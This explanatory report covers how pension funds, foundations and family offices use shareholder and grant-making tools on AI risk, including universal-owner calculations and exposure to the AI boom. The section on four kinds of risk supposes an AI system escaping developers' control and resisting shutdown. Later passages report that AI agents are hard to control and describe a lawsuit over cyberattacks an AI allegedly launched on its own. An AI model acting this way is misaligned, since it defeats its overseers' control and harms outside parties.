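# How foundations, family offices and pension funds act together on AI risk

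## Who are asset owners, and what can they do about AI?

An asset owner is an institution or family that owns invested capital and decides how to manage it. Pension funds, charitable foundations and family offices are asset owners. An asset manager, such as BlackRock or Vanguard, invests money on behalf of asset owners and often casts their votes at company meetings. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024), produced with a research institute of the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments, applies this relationship to AI, with asset owners setting expectations and asset managers carrying them into investment decisions and conversations with companies.

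Most large asset owners hold stakes in companies that build and use AI, whether or not they chose to, because nearly every broad stock fund includes Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Some asset owners now treat AI as a risk to the money in their care and have begun to use their rights as owners to address it. The foundations among them also use their grants.

### Whose money it is, and how much there is

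A pension fund holds the savings that workers and their employers put aside for retirement. A board of trustees, or in some countries a public body, runs the fund and answers to its members, usually with oversight from an employer and a regulator. Under a defined benefit plan, the fund promises a pension of a set size, and the employer or the taxpayer covers the shortfall if returns are poor. Under a defined contribution plan, members receive whatever their own account has grown to and bear any losses themselves. Both kinds of plan have a long horizon, because a member who joins at 25 may still be drawing on the fund sixty years later, but the trustees must also pay current pensions.

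Pension funds are by far the largest of the three kinds. The *Global Pension Assets Study* (2026) from the Thinking Ahead Institute, a non-profit investment research network, puts their assets at $68.3 trillion across 22 countries and territories at the end of 2025, with 66% of that in the United States. In the seven largest markets, defined contribution plans hold 63% of the assets. The OECD's *Pensions and insurance* page gives a higher figure of $78 trillion for the rich countries that belong to the OECD. That figure includes $7.3 trillion in reserves for state pensions that governments pay mainly from current contributions. Without those reserves, the total is close to the $70.3 trillion that IPE (2026), a pensions magazine, reported from the OECD's preliminary data. The $78 trillion equals 106% of GDP, according to Europa Press' *España, entre los países de la OCDE con menos peso del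 ahorro* (2026).

A few institutions hold much of this money. The 300 biggest pension funds hold $27.7 trillion, and the top 20 hold 42.8% of that, or nearly $12 trillion, according to the Thinking Ahead Institute's *The world's largest pension funds 2026* (2026). Exposure to AI companies varies much more than fund size would suggest, because countries differ in how much of their pension money goes into shares. The average share allocation across the seven largest markets is 48%, while IPE reports 90.4% for Poland and 8.3% for Germany.

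A foundation is a charitable body that makes grants, usually from the returns on an endowment, which is invested capital given by a donor. It answers to its own board, and a tax authority or charity regulator checks that its money serves charitable ends. Unlike a pension fund, it has no members to pay, and many foundations intend to last for ever. US private foundations held $1.89 trillion in financial assets in early 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Nonprofit Organizations; Total Financial Assets Held by Private Foundations, Level*, 2026). US law requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets a year on charitable purposes (Fortune, 2026). In practice they spend somewhat more. The accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies (2026) reported $118 billion of giving in 2025 on assets of nearly $1.8 trillion, or between 6% and 7%. A foundation worried about AI can therefore use both the money it gives away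 and the roughly 93% that stays invested.

European foundations are smaller and harder to count. *The Fabric of Giving 2025* (2025), by the European foundations' association Philea, covers 175,000 of them in 34 countries, with €516 billion in assets. That averages less than €3 million each, which is too little to pay for staff who can question a technology company. Philea puts their yearly spending at €76 billion, but this includes money they raise from the public, companies and governments. A narrower study of 20 countries, which Philea (2026) compares with its own, puts grants from endowments at about €20.6 billion.

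A family office is a private organisation that manages the wealth of one family (a single family office) or several (a multi-family office). It answers to almost no one except the family or families it serves. The *Global Family Office Report 2026*, by the bank UBS, describes these investors as thinking in decades and across generations. UBS sells them services and so has an incentive to flatter them, but a family that wants to pass on a fortune does have reason to look far ahead.

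Nobody knows how much family offices hold, and "several trillion dollars" is about as precise as the evidence allows. Deloitte (2024) estimated that there were 8,030 single family offices, with $3.1 trillion in total. *Single Family Office Asset Pools 2025* (2025), by With Intelligence, a firm that sells data on investors, put the total for single family offices at more than $4.67 trillion. The same firm's *Multi-Family Office Asset Pools Report 2026* (2026) put multi-family offices at $5.2 trillion. PwC's *Global Family Office Deals Study 2025* (2025) counts over 7,800 family offices in North America, with average assets of $2.9 billion. That implies more than $22 trillion for North America, over twice the sum of With Intelligence's two figures for the whole world, so the firms must be counting different things.

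Family offices have more freedom than foundations or pension funds. *Single-family offices worth over $4.6 trillion globally* (Maddock, 2025) reports that 92% of single family offices invest in private equity (stakes in companies not traded on a stock exchange), while 70% hold public shares. Family offices increasingly buy private stakes directly rather than through a fund. S&P Global (2026) recorded $12.9 billion of direct family office investments in 2025, more than double the year before. According to UBS, AI is among their top three investment themes for 2026.

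Insurers and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, are also large asset owners. Insurers had total assets of $42 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the *Global Insurance Market Report* (2025) from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS). Sovereign wealth funds had passed $15 trillion by January 2026, according to the data firm Global SWF (2026).

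### From a pay packet to a vote

A nurse who pays into a workplace pension has an economic interest in hundreds or thousands of companies but no shareholder vote at any of them. Her only formal say is that, at some funds, she can help elect a trustee.

The trustees decide how to divide the money between shares, bonds and other assets. If they follow the average for the seven largest markets, $48 of the nurse's $100 goes into shares. They seldom pick the shares themselves. Instead they hire asset managers, with advice from an investment consultant. The consultant has no vote either, but trustees rarely hire a manager the consultant leaves off the shortlist, so a consultant who asks managers about AI has some influence over them.

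The trustees hire a manager, and the manager puts the $48 into an index fund, which buys every share on a published list in proportion to its market value. If one AI company makes up 5% of the list, $2.40 of the nurse's money goes into its shares. No one along the way has judged whether that company is a good investment or a safe one.

The vote that comes with the $2.40 belongs to the index fund, which owns the share. The pension fund owns units in the index fund, and these carry no vote at the AI company. The asset manager casts the vote, often after reading the recommendation of a proxy adviser (a firm that researches company ballots for investors). There are two common ways for a pension fund to gain a say. A large fund can have the manager run a separate account, in which the pension fund owns the shares itself and can vote them or tell the manager how to. Some managers also let clients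 in a pooled fund choose from a menu of voting policies, and then apply the chosen policy to the client's portion of the shares. If a trustee board does neither, the manager decides how to vote, even if the board has its own policy on AI.

The legal scholar Katelouzou, in *Who Are Institutional Investors Really Stewards For?*, describes savers as exposed to companies but several steps removed from the use of shareholder rights. Shareholders who do use those rights can still be outvoted, because many technology companies have dual-class shares, a structure in which some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. In 2025 a Canadian non-profit, the Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), asked Alphabet to assess the human rights impact of its AI-driven advertising. The request won 37.7% of the independent vote but 14.3% of the overall vote, according to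 *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, by Makinde and Lee of SHARE.

When an AI lab has no publicly traded shares, a pension fund or foundation can invest in it through a venture capital fund. It joins the fund as a limited partner, an investor who supplies money but does not choose the fund's investments. The fund's manager picks the companies and holds any votes or board seats that come with the deal. The limited partner has a contract with the fund but no direct claim on the lab. A family office that buys its stake directly can negotiate with the lab itself.

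### The tools and whom they reach

Stewardship is investors' term for using their rights and influence to protect long-term value. In a computer analysis of hundreds of British stewardship reports, Katelouzou found that some investors used the word to mean voting and meetings with individual companies, while others meant work on whole markets. For AI, it helps to name each tool separately.

| Tool | What the asset owner does | Whom it reaches |
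|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Asks a company, in private or in public, to change what it does or discloses | The company's directors and executives |
| Proxy voting | Votes its shares without attending the meeting | The board, on whatever is on the ballot |
| Shareholder proposal | Puts its own request on the ballot; in the United States the result usually does not bind the company | The board and every other shareholder |
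| Vote against a director | Opposes the re-election of, say, the head of the committee that oversees AI | One named person on the board |
| Instructions to managers | Writes expectations on AI into the contract, or chooses managers by their voting record | The asset manager, and through it many companies |
| Exclusion | Sells a company's shares or refuses to buy them | The owner's own portfolio, and the company if it needs new money |
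| Terms in private funds | Negotiates conditions before it commits money | The fund's manager, and through it companies without public shares |
| Policy advocacy | Argues for laws and standards | Governments and regulators, and so all companies |
| Grants | Pays for research, testing, campaigns or journalism | Researchers, charities and public debate |

Makinde and Lee count about 55 shareholder proposals on AI in the United States and Canada across 2024 and 2025. A proposal can lead to an agreement with the company without going to a vote. The American union federation AFL-CIO asked several companies to report on their use of AI, and in 2024 it withdrew its proposals at Disney and Comcast after reaching agreements with them.

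Exclusion is often a weaker tool than it looks. When a pension fund sells shares on a stock exchange, another investor buys them, so the company has as much money as before, while the fund loses its vote and its meetings with the company. Refusing to invest has more effect when a company is raising new capital, as AI developers often are. Trustees whose money is in an ordinary index fund cannot exclude a single company without moving to a different fund.

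All three kinds of owner can use most of the tools, but grants are the exception. Pension fund trustees hold other people's retirement savings under a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act prudently and in those people's interest, so they cannot give the money to a research charity just because they like its work. A foundation exists to make such grants, and a family can use its own money as it likes.

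The World Economic Forum advises investors to put their own use of AI in order first, then find out where AI matters most in their portfolio, and only then approach companies, managers, regulators and standard-setters. This is sensible advice for a fund with thousands of holdings and a stewardship team of six, but whether it leads to the right companies depends on which risk the fund is concerned about.

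### Four kinds of AI risk

The most familiar kind is harm to one company. The American property firm Zillow relied on its pricing models to buy and resell houses. In 2021 the housing market cooled, the models did not adjust, and Zillow lost about $881 million on the business, according to the World Economic Forum. Zillow's shareholders bore the loss, but a pension fund with a small stake in Zillow among thousands of holdings would hardly have noticed. Zillow itself had every reason to avoid a repeat.

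Investors can lose money on AI even if no AI system fails, because share prices may have risen ahead of profits. The Thinking Ahead Institute attributes part of the stock market's strength in 2025 to the boom in AI investment, and sees a wide range of possible outcomes. If a fall in AI valuations pulled the whole stock market down by 30%, a fund with 48% of its assets in shares would lose about 14% of its value. Across the seven largest pension markets, which hold $62 trillion, a loss of that size would be roughly $9 trillion. Trustees deal with this risk by changing what they hold. Pressing a company to be careful with its models does nothing to correct an inflated share price, and could conceivably help to bring it down.

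System-level risk is a risk to the economy or society as a whole, which an investor cannot avoid by diversifying. Mass job loss is the standard example. Makinde and Lee count employment among the systemic effects of AI and cite a United Nations estimate that AI could automate work in a third of jobs in advanced economies, while improving many others. If large numbers of people lost their wages, a pension fund would suffer because the companies it owns would have fewer customers and because fewer workers would be paying into the fund. Yet each company that cut staff might benefit. The "universal owner" argument for investor action is based on this conflict between the interests of a single company and those of an investor who owns part of every company.

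The last kind of risk is catastrophe from advanced AI systems. A model might, for instance, give a small group the expertise to make and release an engineered virus, or a system might escape its developers' control and resist being shut down. This is also a system-level risk, since no portfolio is safe from it, but it needs separate treatment for practical reasons. The danger comes mainly from a handful of frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, whereas almost any employer can contribute to job loss. There is also no record of past losses from which to estimate the cost, and an investor cannot count on recovering afterwards.

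Investors' guides cover catastrophic risk only briefly. The World Economic Forum reproduces a list of nine risks, acknowledged to be incomplete, that includes privacy, bias and copyright. The closest item to catastrophe is "malicious use", and the example given is cyberattacks. The systemic column in Makinde and Lee's table lists jobs, intellectual property, control of technologies, productivity and climate change. A fund could work carefully through both lists without ever asking a lab whether it can contain its strongest model.

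### Degrees of acting together

"Acting together" covers arrangements with very different requirements for those who join. In the loosest, two pension funds each decide to vote for better reporting on AI, without coordinating or ever speaking to each other. A company may well respond to their combined votes.

Asset owners can share information through groups such as Britain's Asset Owner Council, formed in 2024 by the merger of two pension groups. The council has 65 members and counts pension schemes, endowments and family offices as asset owners, according to *The Asset Owner Council (AOC)* by PRI, the responsible-investment body that runs its secretariat. Members compare methods, help smaller funds and coordinate their approaches to regulators. The council's stated aims do not include voting together at company meetings.

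In a joint letter, investors sign a single request to a company. Signing takes little effort and shows the company how much capital is held by investors who share a concern, though a signatory can still vote against the same request a month later. Joint engagement takes staff time and some discipline, because several investors have to agree on what they want, choose one investor to lead, and meet the company as a group over months or years. The law on shareholders who act in concert becomes relevant at this stage.

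Binding common rules are the strongest form of joint action. Members promise to vote a certain way, or to withhold money from any lab that fails an agreed test, and they give up the right to decide case by case. Someone then has to check whether each member kept the promise, and members that broke it have to face a penalty, even if only expulsion.

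## What do asset owners gain or lose by acting on AI risk?

A pension fund that presses a company about AI pays for staff time and advice, and most of any benefit goes to people outside the fund. The best-known reason to do it anyway is the universal-owner argument, which applies to investors so diversified that when one holding harms the others, they bear the loss.

### The universal-owner argument

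The American corporate governance writers Robert Monks and Nell Minow introduced the term "universal owner" in the 1990s, and James Hawley and Andrew Williams built a theory around it in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). Suppose a chemical plant dumps waste in a river. An investor who owns shares only in the plant profits from this, because someone else pays to clean the water. But a fund that also owns the water company downstream bears the cleaning cost through that holding. Selling its shares in the plant would not help, since the plant would go on dumping. The fund is better off if the plant stops, as long as the dumping costs its other holdings more than it saves the plant.

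Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance*, written with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability, applies this reasoning to AI. Railpen manages more than £34 billion for over 350,000 members of British pension schemes, chiefly railway workers, and calls itself a universal owner. It takes its definition of the term from the researcher Ellen Quigley, who argues that pension funds can reduce systemic risks such as climate change and pandemics only by changing what happens in the real economy. Railpen expects AI to change whole economies over the long term and concludes that long-term investors must deal with it.

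Railpen then sets the long-term risks aside because they are "virtually unknown" and builds its framework around the short and medium term, though it promises to keep watching the rest. This is understandable for a team that soon has to question companies, but it leaves out the risks that best fit the universal-owner argument. A chatbot that gives customers wrong answers mostly hurts the company that runs it, and that company's own shareholders already have a reason to complain.

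*AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), by the American shareholder group Majority Action, distinguishes firm-level from system-level risk. It argues that unchecked AI threatens the stability of social, economic and political systems, and that investors should reduce the danger to protect their whole portfolios. It contrasts two small American public funds, which ask whether poor oversight of AI has hurt a company's own shareholders, with Railpen, whose voting policy also covers harm to others. If a retailer replaced 10,000 staff with software and its profits rose, the American funds would find no problem under their test, while Railpen would also consider the lost jobs. The system-level harms that Majority Action lists include discrimination, misinformation, emissions and unemployment, but not losing control of an advanced AI system.

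### A worked example

Whether the argument gives a particular fund a reason to act depends on the amounts involved. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an AI company is about to release a model without a round of safety testing. The testing would cost the company $2 billion in delays and lost sales, but would save other companies $20 billion in fraud and repairs. An investor who owned the entire market would gain $18 billion if the company did the testing.

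A real fund owns a small share of the market, and it can only improve the odds that the company agrees. It gains by acting alone only if

s × (E − C) × Δp > k

where s is the fund's share of the market, E the harm avoided elsewhere, C the cost to the AI company, Δp the added chance of success and k the fund's own cost. Take a fund with 0.1% of the market, which could raise the chance of success by two percentage points by spending $1 million. If the company does the testing, the fund's holdings gain 0.1% of $18 billion, or $18 million. Two per cent of that is $360,000. The fund would be spending $1 million to get $360,000, so it stays out.

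Now suppose fifty such funds share a $5 million effort with a 30% chance of success. Each pays $100,000 and expects to gain $5.4 million (30% of $18 million). But if one fund's exit would lower the chance of success by half a percentage point, leaving would save that fund $100,000 and reduce its expected gain by only $90,000.

| The fund's choice | Chance of success it adds | Expected gain to the fund | Cost to the fund | Net result |
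|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 2 points | $360,000 | $1,000,000 | −$640,000 |
| Join an effort by fifty funds, compared with no effort at all | 30 points | $5,400,000 | $100,000 | +$5,300,000 |
| Stay in when the other 49 will go ahead anyway | 0.5 points | $90,000 | $100,000 | −$10,000 |

So the fund leaves and hopes the other 49 carry on, which is free riding. But each of the 49 can make the same calculation. If they all leave, each saves $100,000 and loses an expected $5.4 million.

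A fund in this example gains only $10,000 by leaving, so small changes can remove the incentive. If each exit lowered the chance of success by 0.6 points, leaving would cost a fund $108,000 and it would stay. A group is therefore more stable if every member brings something the others lack, such as a long relationship with the company's chair, than if most members only add their names. Lowering the cost of taking part also makes a group more stable. A fund that can take part for $5,000 has no reason to leave, which helps explain why joint letters are popular, though a cheap letter may also do less to persuade the company.

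With these figures, a fund must own about 0.28% of the market before acting alone pays for itself, and very few funds are that large. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so it would expect to get back $5.4 million for the $1 million it spends and should act even if no one else does. Other funds could then benefit without contributing.

Railpen's assets are less than 0.1% of the world's pension savings, so by this rule it should not act. It has acted anyway, in a way that fits the example fairly well. Writing a framework costs less than running a campaign, and Railpen published its framework for other investors to use, which lowers the cost to the next fund. It did so because it thought improving its own approach would not be enough.

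### Where the argument is weak

The calculation counts only harm that reaches share prices. Suppose the untested model does $20 billion of harm, but $18.5 billion of it falls on households and only $1.5 billion on companies in the portfolio. Testing still costs the AI company $2 billion. As an investor, the fund is better off if the company skips the tests, even though the world would be $18 billion better off if it ran them. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita made a similar objection about climate change in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023). Investors' portfolios are concentrated in rich countries, while much of the damage from warming falls on poor ones.

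Quigley lists pandemics among the risks that a universal owner cannot escape, but Covid did surprisingly little damage to share portfolios. It killed more than a million people in 2020, yet the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, finished the year higher than it started. Governments had borrowed heavily to support the economy, so future taxpayers took on much of the cost. An AI-assisted pandemic might well do more damage to markets, but portfolios would not necessarily lose value in proportion to the number of deaths.

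The probabilities are also close to guesswork. If the lone fund's effort adds between half a percentage point and ten points to the chance of success, its expected gain is between $90,000 and $1.8 million, which could be less or more than its $1 million cost. Even insurers struggle to price AI risk, Railpen reports, because they have little historical data on how models perform and the technology changes so fast. A trustee can get almost any answer by adjusting Δp, and may be tempted to choose the value that supports what the board already wanted to do.

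The financial case for testing weakens the further away the harm is, because investors value money received later less than money in hand. At a discount rate of 7% a year, avoiding $20 billion of harm in twenty years is worth about $5.2 billion today. If the harm is more than 34 years away, avoiding it is worth less than the $2 billion that testing costs now, so the fund has no financial reason to ask for testing, even though a member who is 25 today would not yet have retired when the harm occurred.

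Asset managers often have far less than 34 years. *Megszólalt a brit felügyelet* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.hu, describes complaints to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British asset managers. Pension trustees had dismissed managers whose returns fell behind because they held fewer technology shares to spread their risk. The regulator plans to remind trustees to consider how a manager limits concentration as well as its recent returns. Pension funds also sacked cautious managers shortly before the dot-com crash of 2000 proved them right. Holding too few technology shares is different from holding them and asking awkward questions, but a manager whose clients compare returns every year will still hesitate to support a request that could cost an AI company $2 billion in the near term.

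A purely financial calculation gives surprisingly little weight to preventing extinction, because an investor can lose no more than everything it owns. This is so even though extinction seems to be the perfect universal-owner risk. No portfolio can hedge it, since nobody would be left to pay out or collect, so the only protection is to make it less likely. The world's pension savings come to about $68 trillion, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth about $68 million to all pension savers together, considered purely as investors. The same cut would save more than 8,000 lives on average, since more than eight billion people are alive. That works out to about $8,500 per life, so anyone who values those lives more highly needs a reason other than financial return to spend more on preventing extinction.

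Trustees and managers also have little incentive to consider extinction risk, because they are judged by returns, and people can compare returns only in futures where people still exist. A manager who bought AI shares and ignored a small risk of extinction would seem to have been right in every future where anyone was left to check. A fund can still decide that its members' survival is part of their interest, and most members would presumably agree, but it has to make that decision separately because a calculation of returns doesn't include survival.

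### Owners who profit from the race

The rule above assumes that the fund owns the same share of the AI company as of everything else. Many owners do not. If a is the investor's share of the AI company and s its share of the rest of the market, the condition for acting alone becomes

(s × E − a × C) × Δp > k

In the example, the harm avoided is ten times the cost, so an investor loses money overall from testing if its share of the AI company is more than ten times its share of the rest of the market. For a family that owns 2% of the AI company and 0.1% of everything else, testing would save its other holdings $20 million but cost its AI stake $40 million. The family therefore has a financial reason to oppose the request that fifty pension funds would like to make. A foundation whose endowment came from an AI founder's shares could be in the same position.

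If one lab delays a model and customers go to a rival, the lab loses those sales, but a fund that owns both companies loses very little. Suppose $1.5 billion of the $2 billion moves to rivals that the fund also owns. The cost to the fund's portfolio is then based on the remaining $500 million, which strengthens the case for asking. But the rival may skip the tests too, in which case much of the $20 billion of harm happens anyway. A universal owner therefore has more reason to want a rule that applies to every lab than a promise from one.

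A universal owner also owns the companies that could benefit from AI. If slowing AI down delayed productivity gains across the economy, the cost would spread far beyond the labs and could easily exceed $20 billion. This is probably the most serious objection to using the universal-owner argument for catastrophic risk. The argument works well for a precaution that is cheap compared with the harm it prevents. A long pause in development would be expensive for almost every holding, so to support one on these grounds, a fund would have to believe that the danger was both large and likely to affect the value of its portfolio.

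### Exposure to the AI boom

Most trustees hear more about overpriced AI shares than about the other issues in this section. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026, section 2) found that AI companies made up about half of the value of the S&P 500, up from around a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 makes up about half of the value of the world's listed shares. A pension fund with the average 48% of its assets in shares, held in proportion to the world market, therefore has about 12% of its members' money in large American AI companies.

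In June, Britain's biggest workplace pension fund, Nest, had about 11% of its £68.4 billion (roughly £7.5 billion) in the shares and bonds of just eleven chipmakers and data-centre companies, according to Portfolio.hu's *Kimondta a felügyelet* (2026).

Bank of England staff modelled what would happen if investors lost faith in AI profits. In their scenario, American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, companies everywhere pay more to borrow, and Britain's GDP drops by 2.2 percentage points, but British banks survive. A pension fund with the average allocation to shares, half of them American, would lose about 11% of its total value on the American shares alone.

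In November 2026 the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 20% before recovering part of the loss, Portfolio.hu reported. Broader indices fell by only 4% to 6% over three months, and even then the Bank of England considered share prices stretched on some measures, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. One trigger, the brief departure of Nvidia's chief executive, had no connection with AI safety or AI demand. Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value between its October peak and the aftermath of that departure, according to Fitzpatrick's *Does Nvidia put your pension and investments at risk?*

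Trustees who think shares are expensive usually move money into other assets, such as bonds, but AI companies now borrow heavily in the bond markets too. Five companies, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, build most of the largest data centres. At the end of 2025 they accounted for 3% of outstanding American investment-grade debt (bonds from financially strong borrowers), but by May 2026 they had issued over 15% of that year's new bonds, according to the Bank of England. Their AI-related bond issues should exceed $305 billion for the year, about 8% of all issues by investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability* (2026), a Dow Jones story. The percentages differ because they cover different markets and periods, but both show a fast-growing share.

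Much of the borrowing is hard to see. Companies keep debt off their own balance sheets by setting up separate legal entities to own data centres, while promising to pay rent or cover losses. The Bank of England puts the five companies' debts and off-balance-sheet promises at over $4 trillion in total, according to *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* from the Chinese-language news site 世界新聞網. Some of the financing is also circular. A chipmaker may invest in an AI lab that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, which makes both look healthier than their outside customers would justify. The November edition of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was now more likely to spread to another.

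An asset owner can hold the same risk through several investments. Its share fund might hold Nvidia, its bond fund might lend to Oracle, its property fund might own a data centre, and its infrastructure fund might have a stake in the power station next door. All of these may fall together if demand for AI disappoints, even though each looks like a sensible way to diversify away from the others.

The Pensions Regulator, which supervises British workplace pensions, told trustees to look for hidden AI risks in guidance it published in October 2026. According to Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios*, trustees should add up direct and indirect exposure across the whole portfolio and test it against a severe but plausible fall in the market. They should also ask whether diversification would still work in a downturn, question their advisers, and act in proportion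 to what they find. A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that index funds can automatically become more concentrated as AI shares rise. Defined contribution funds need a plan for talking to members quickly in a downturn, so that fewer people panic and sell at the bottom.

The guidance does not order anyone to sell, according to *بريطانيا تطالب بفحص محافظ التقاعد الاستثمارية* (2026), an article on the Arabic-language news site Arab48. Small schemes may struggle to follow it. Portfolio.hu reported that only a quarter of schemes with fewer than 100 members have a formal risk-management framework, compared with about 90% of large ones. The asset manager L&G, which looks after more than £200 billion of pension money, replied that it had been spreading investments across regions and sectors since well before the AI boom.

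The regulator counts tighter AI rules among the events that could make AI-linked assets fall in value together, yet a fund worried about catastrophe might lobby for those rules. A trustee who follows the guidance will see a financial risk in mandatory safety tests as well as in their absence. The guidance doesn't require trustees to ask an AI company how it controls its models, and a board could satisfy every item on the regulator's list by adjusting its portfolio.

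A fund that sold some of its AI shares would pay less of the cost of any precaution it asked for, so by the formula above it would have more reason to ask, but it would also have fewer shareholder votes.

### Accidents and lawsuits

Exposure on this scale gives even investors who care only about returns some reason to care about AI safety, because an accident at one lab could damage the whole sector. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, listed weakening public trust as one way AI investment could threaten financial stability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). If a serious accident took 20% off the value of Nest's eleven AI holdings, its members would lose about £1.5 billion, even if Nest didn't own the lab responsible.

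The Bank of England goes a little further in its November stability report, writing that recent incidents have illustrated how difficult it is to control AI agents, both singly and in groups. It links this to growing cyber and operational risks. That brings loss of control into a financial regulator's work, although the harm in question is a bank's computers going down rather than human extinction.

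The record of past losses is less persuasive. Railpen cites Google, whose shares fell 9% in a day, wiping out $100 billion of value, after its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake. Railpen calls this a short-term loss, and a fund that kept its shares has little reason to regret it, given that investors supplied Google's parent Alphabet with almost $85 billion of new share capital in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Railpen also mentions a €15 million fine on OpenAI for breaking European privacy law, which is tiny for a company that raises billions. The AI Incident Database recorded 123 incidents in 2023, about a third more than in 2022, but it includes alleged harms and near misses and has little information on shareholders' losses.

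Lawsuits could become more expensive for AI developers. Portfolio.hu reported that OpenAI faced a lawsuit in November 2026 over cyberattacks that its AI had launched on its own. A large award of damages would make the developer pay for harm to outsiders, so its shareholders would want better controls even if they ignored the effect on their other investments. This only works for harms that leave someone able to bring a lawsuit and a company able to pay.

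Investors may also be underestimating ordinary failures of oversight. The AI Company Data Initiative, which collected information on almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors, found a widening gap between their ambitions for AI and how they govern it. Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it* calls this a potentially "unpriced risk". If that is right, a fund can profit by getting companies to fix the problem before the market notices. But the same could be said of almost any weakness in corporate governance, and a gap in a company's paperwork does not prove that the company will lose money.

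### Jobs, missions and family names

Members of a pension fund earn wages as well as owning shares, and AI could raise the value of their shares while taking away their wages. A worker might earn $50,000 a year and have $100,000 in her pension. If AI raises the value of her pension by 10% but puts her out of work for a year, she gains $10,000 and loses $50,000, though her fund will report only the gain.

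Majority Action reports that CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, spoke to executives of 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effects on their workers, and that Connecticut's pension funds are questioning companies about what the funds call a "Just AI Transition". CalSTRS chose companies in labour-intensive industries such as retail, restaurants and health care. Its members are teachers, so it was looking more at the wider economy than at their jobs. Majority Action says that CalSTRS and the Connecticut funds mainly want information at this stage.

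Foundations can count benefits that don't show up in their investment returns. Suppose the lone fund in the example is a health foundation with so little invested that its own financial gain from the testing is close to zero. It would still be willing to spend $60 million in grants to prevent the harm the untested model would do to patients. Raising the chance of success by two percentage points is then worth $1.2 million to it, so it should spend the $1 million. The same reasoning applies to extinction, because a foundation can value the lives directly without working out how their loss would affect share prices. Of the three kinds of asset owner, foundations have the clearest reason to act on catastrophic risk, provided their charitable purposes allow it.

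A family office can reason in the same way if the family wants it to. Families may also care about their reputation, especially if their name is attached to a business or a charity, and an early investor in a lab that caused a disaster would be easy to blame. But this incentive is hard to rely on because many family offices keep their investments private. The public would often never learn who had backed the lab, whereas early investors in a successful lab tend to become known.

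### What 800 institutions were doing with their money

Despite these reasons for caution, 96% of institutional investors in one survey said they were investing in AI. Nuveen, an American asset manager, and the research firm CoreData surveyed decision-makers at 800 institutions in 30 countries, with nearly $17 trillion in combined assets, in October and November 2025. Three-quarters expected AI to bring a profound increase in productivity over the next decade, and 63% called it the biggest trend affecting their investment decisions over the next five years.

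The 96% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the survey's "AI-related opportunities" include power generation as well as chips and models, and anyone with a broad share fund owns Microsoft. The respondents worked for pension funds, insurers, endowments, foundations, sovereign wealth funds and central banks with at least $500 million each. That threshold leaves out most foundations, and Nuveen's list does not include family offices. Nuveen also has a commercial interest in reporting enthusiasm, because it sells investments in the clean energy and data centres that it describes as opportunities.

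Asset owners can invest in AI companies and still act on AI risk, since only shareholders can vote. They will have more to vote on as AI companies list their shares. Anthropic, a leading frontier AI lab, listed its shares in November 2026, in one of the largest offerings in history, according to Portfolio.hu. As index providers add such companies to their indexes, pension savers become part-owners of frontier labs.

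The survey does show which requests are likely to find support. Institutions that expect large gains from AI will count anything that slows it down as a cost. They have good reason to ask for better testing, clearer board oversight or stronger security, which cost little next to the profits they hope for. But an institution that shares the majority's optimism would need a strong reason unrelated to its investments to ask a lab to hold back its best model.

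## How have pension funds organised, and what do they ask of companies?

Pension funds have mostly acted on AI risk individually. A few have adopted rules on when to vote against a company's directors, and others campaign on jobs or on how much technology companies are spending. Railpen has designed a scoring system for other investors to copy. Funds do join coalitions, but asset managers lead the largest one.

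### Rules for voting against directors

A pension fund's voting policy sets out in advance when the fund may vote against a company's directors. In February 2025, San Francisco's public pension fund became the first in the United States to cover AI in its policy, which Majority Action reproduces. The fund expects companies to have strong internal rules for AI and to explain how the board oversees it, but it will generally not vote against directors over these points without evidence that weak oversight of AI caused material harm to shareholders. If there is such evidence, the fund works out which directors were responsible and may vote against them if it finds the board's oversight, response or disclosure inadequate.

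Vermont's fund followed with a similar rule in March 2025. It reviews directors case by case once poor oversight has materially affected shareholders. It also expects boards to consider bias and fairness, on the grounds that these can affect a company's long-term value.

These funds are small, with roughly $33 billion and $7 billion. Florida's State Board of Administration, which has $257 billion, adopted a broader rule in the same year, according to Pension Policy International's *US pension funds to target directors over AI oversight failings*. Even if no one has lost money, Florida may oppose the directors responsible for AI if a company's board has failed to set risk guidelines, review management's proposals and build its own expertise. Florida also promised to support "reasonable" shareholder proposals for disclosure about AI.

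Majority Action reported in February 2026 that none of the 25 largest American public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in its voting policy, though Florida's fund, one of the largest in the country, seems to have been an exception even then. In April, the largest fund, California's CalPERS, added a sentence on AI to its policy. CalPERS may now withhold votes from directors where it sees evidence of "failed and/or insufficient oversight of AI-related risks", according to *Voting Guidelines* (Ervine, 2026).

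CalPERS's rule does not require any harm to have happened, and it does not define "insufficient". In 2025, Lindsey Stewart of the research firm Morningstar Sustainalytics predicted that few funds would adopt AI-specific policies on directors, because many were making their policies less detailed to keep their options open. CalPERS has adopted such a policy and still kept its options open, since its rule leaves staff free to act in almost any case or in none.

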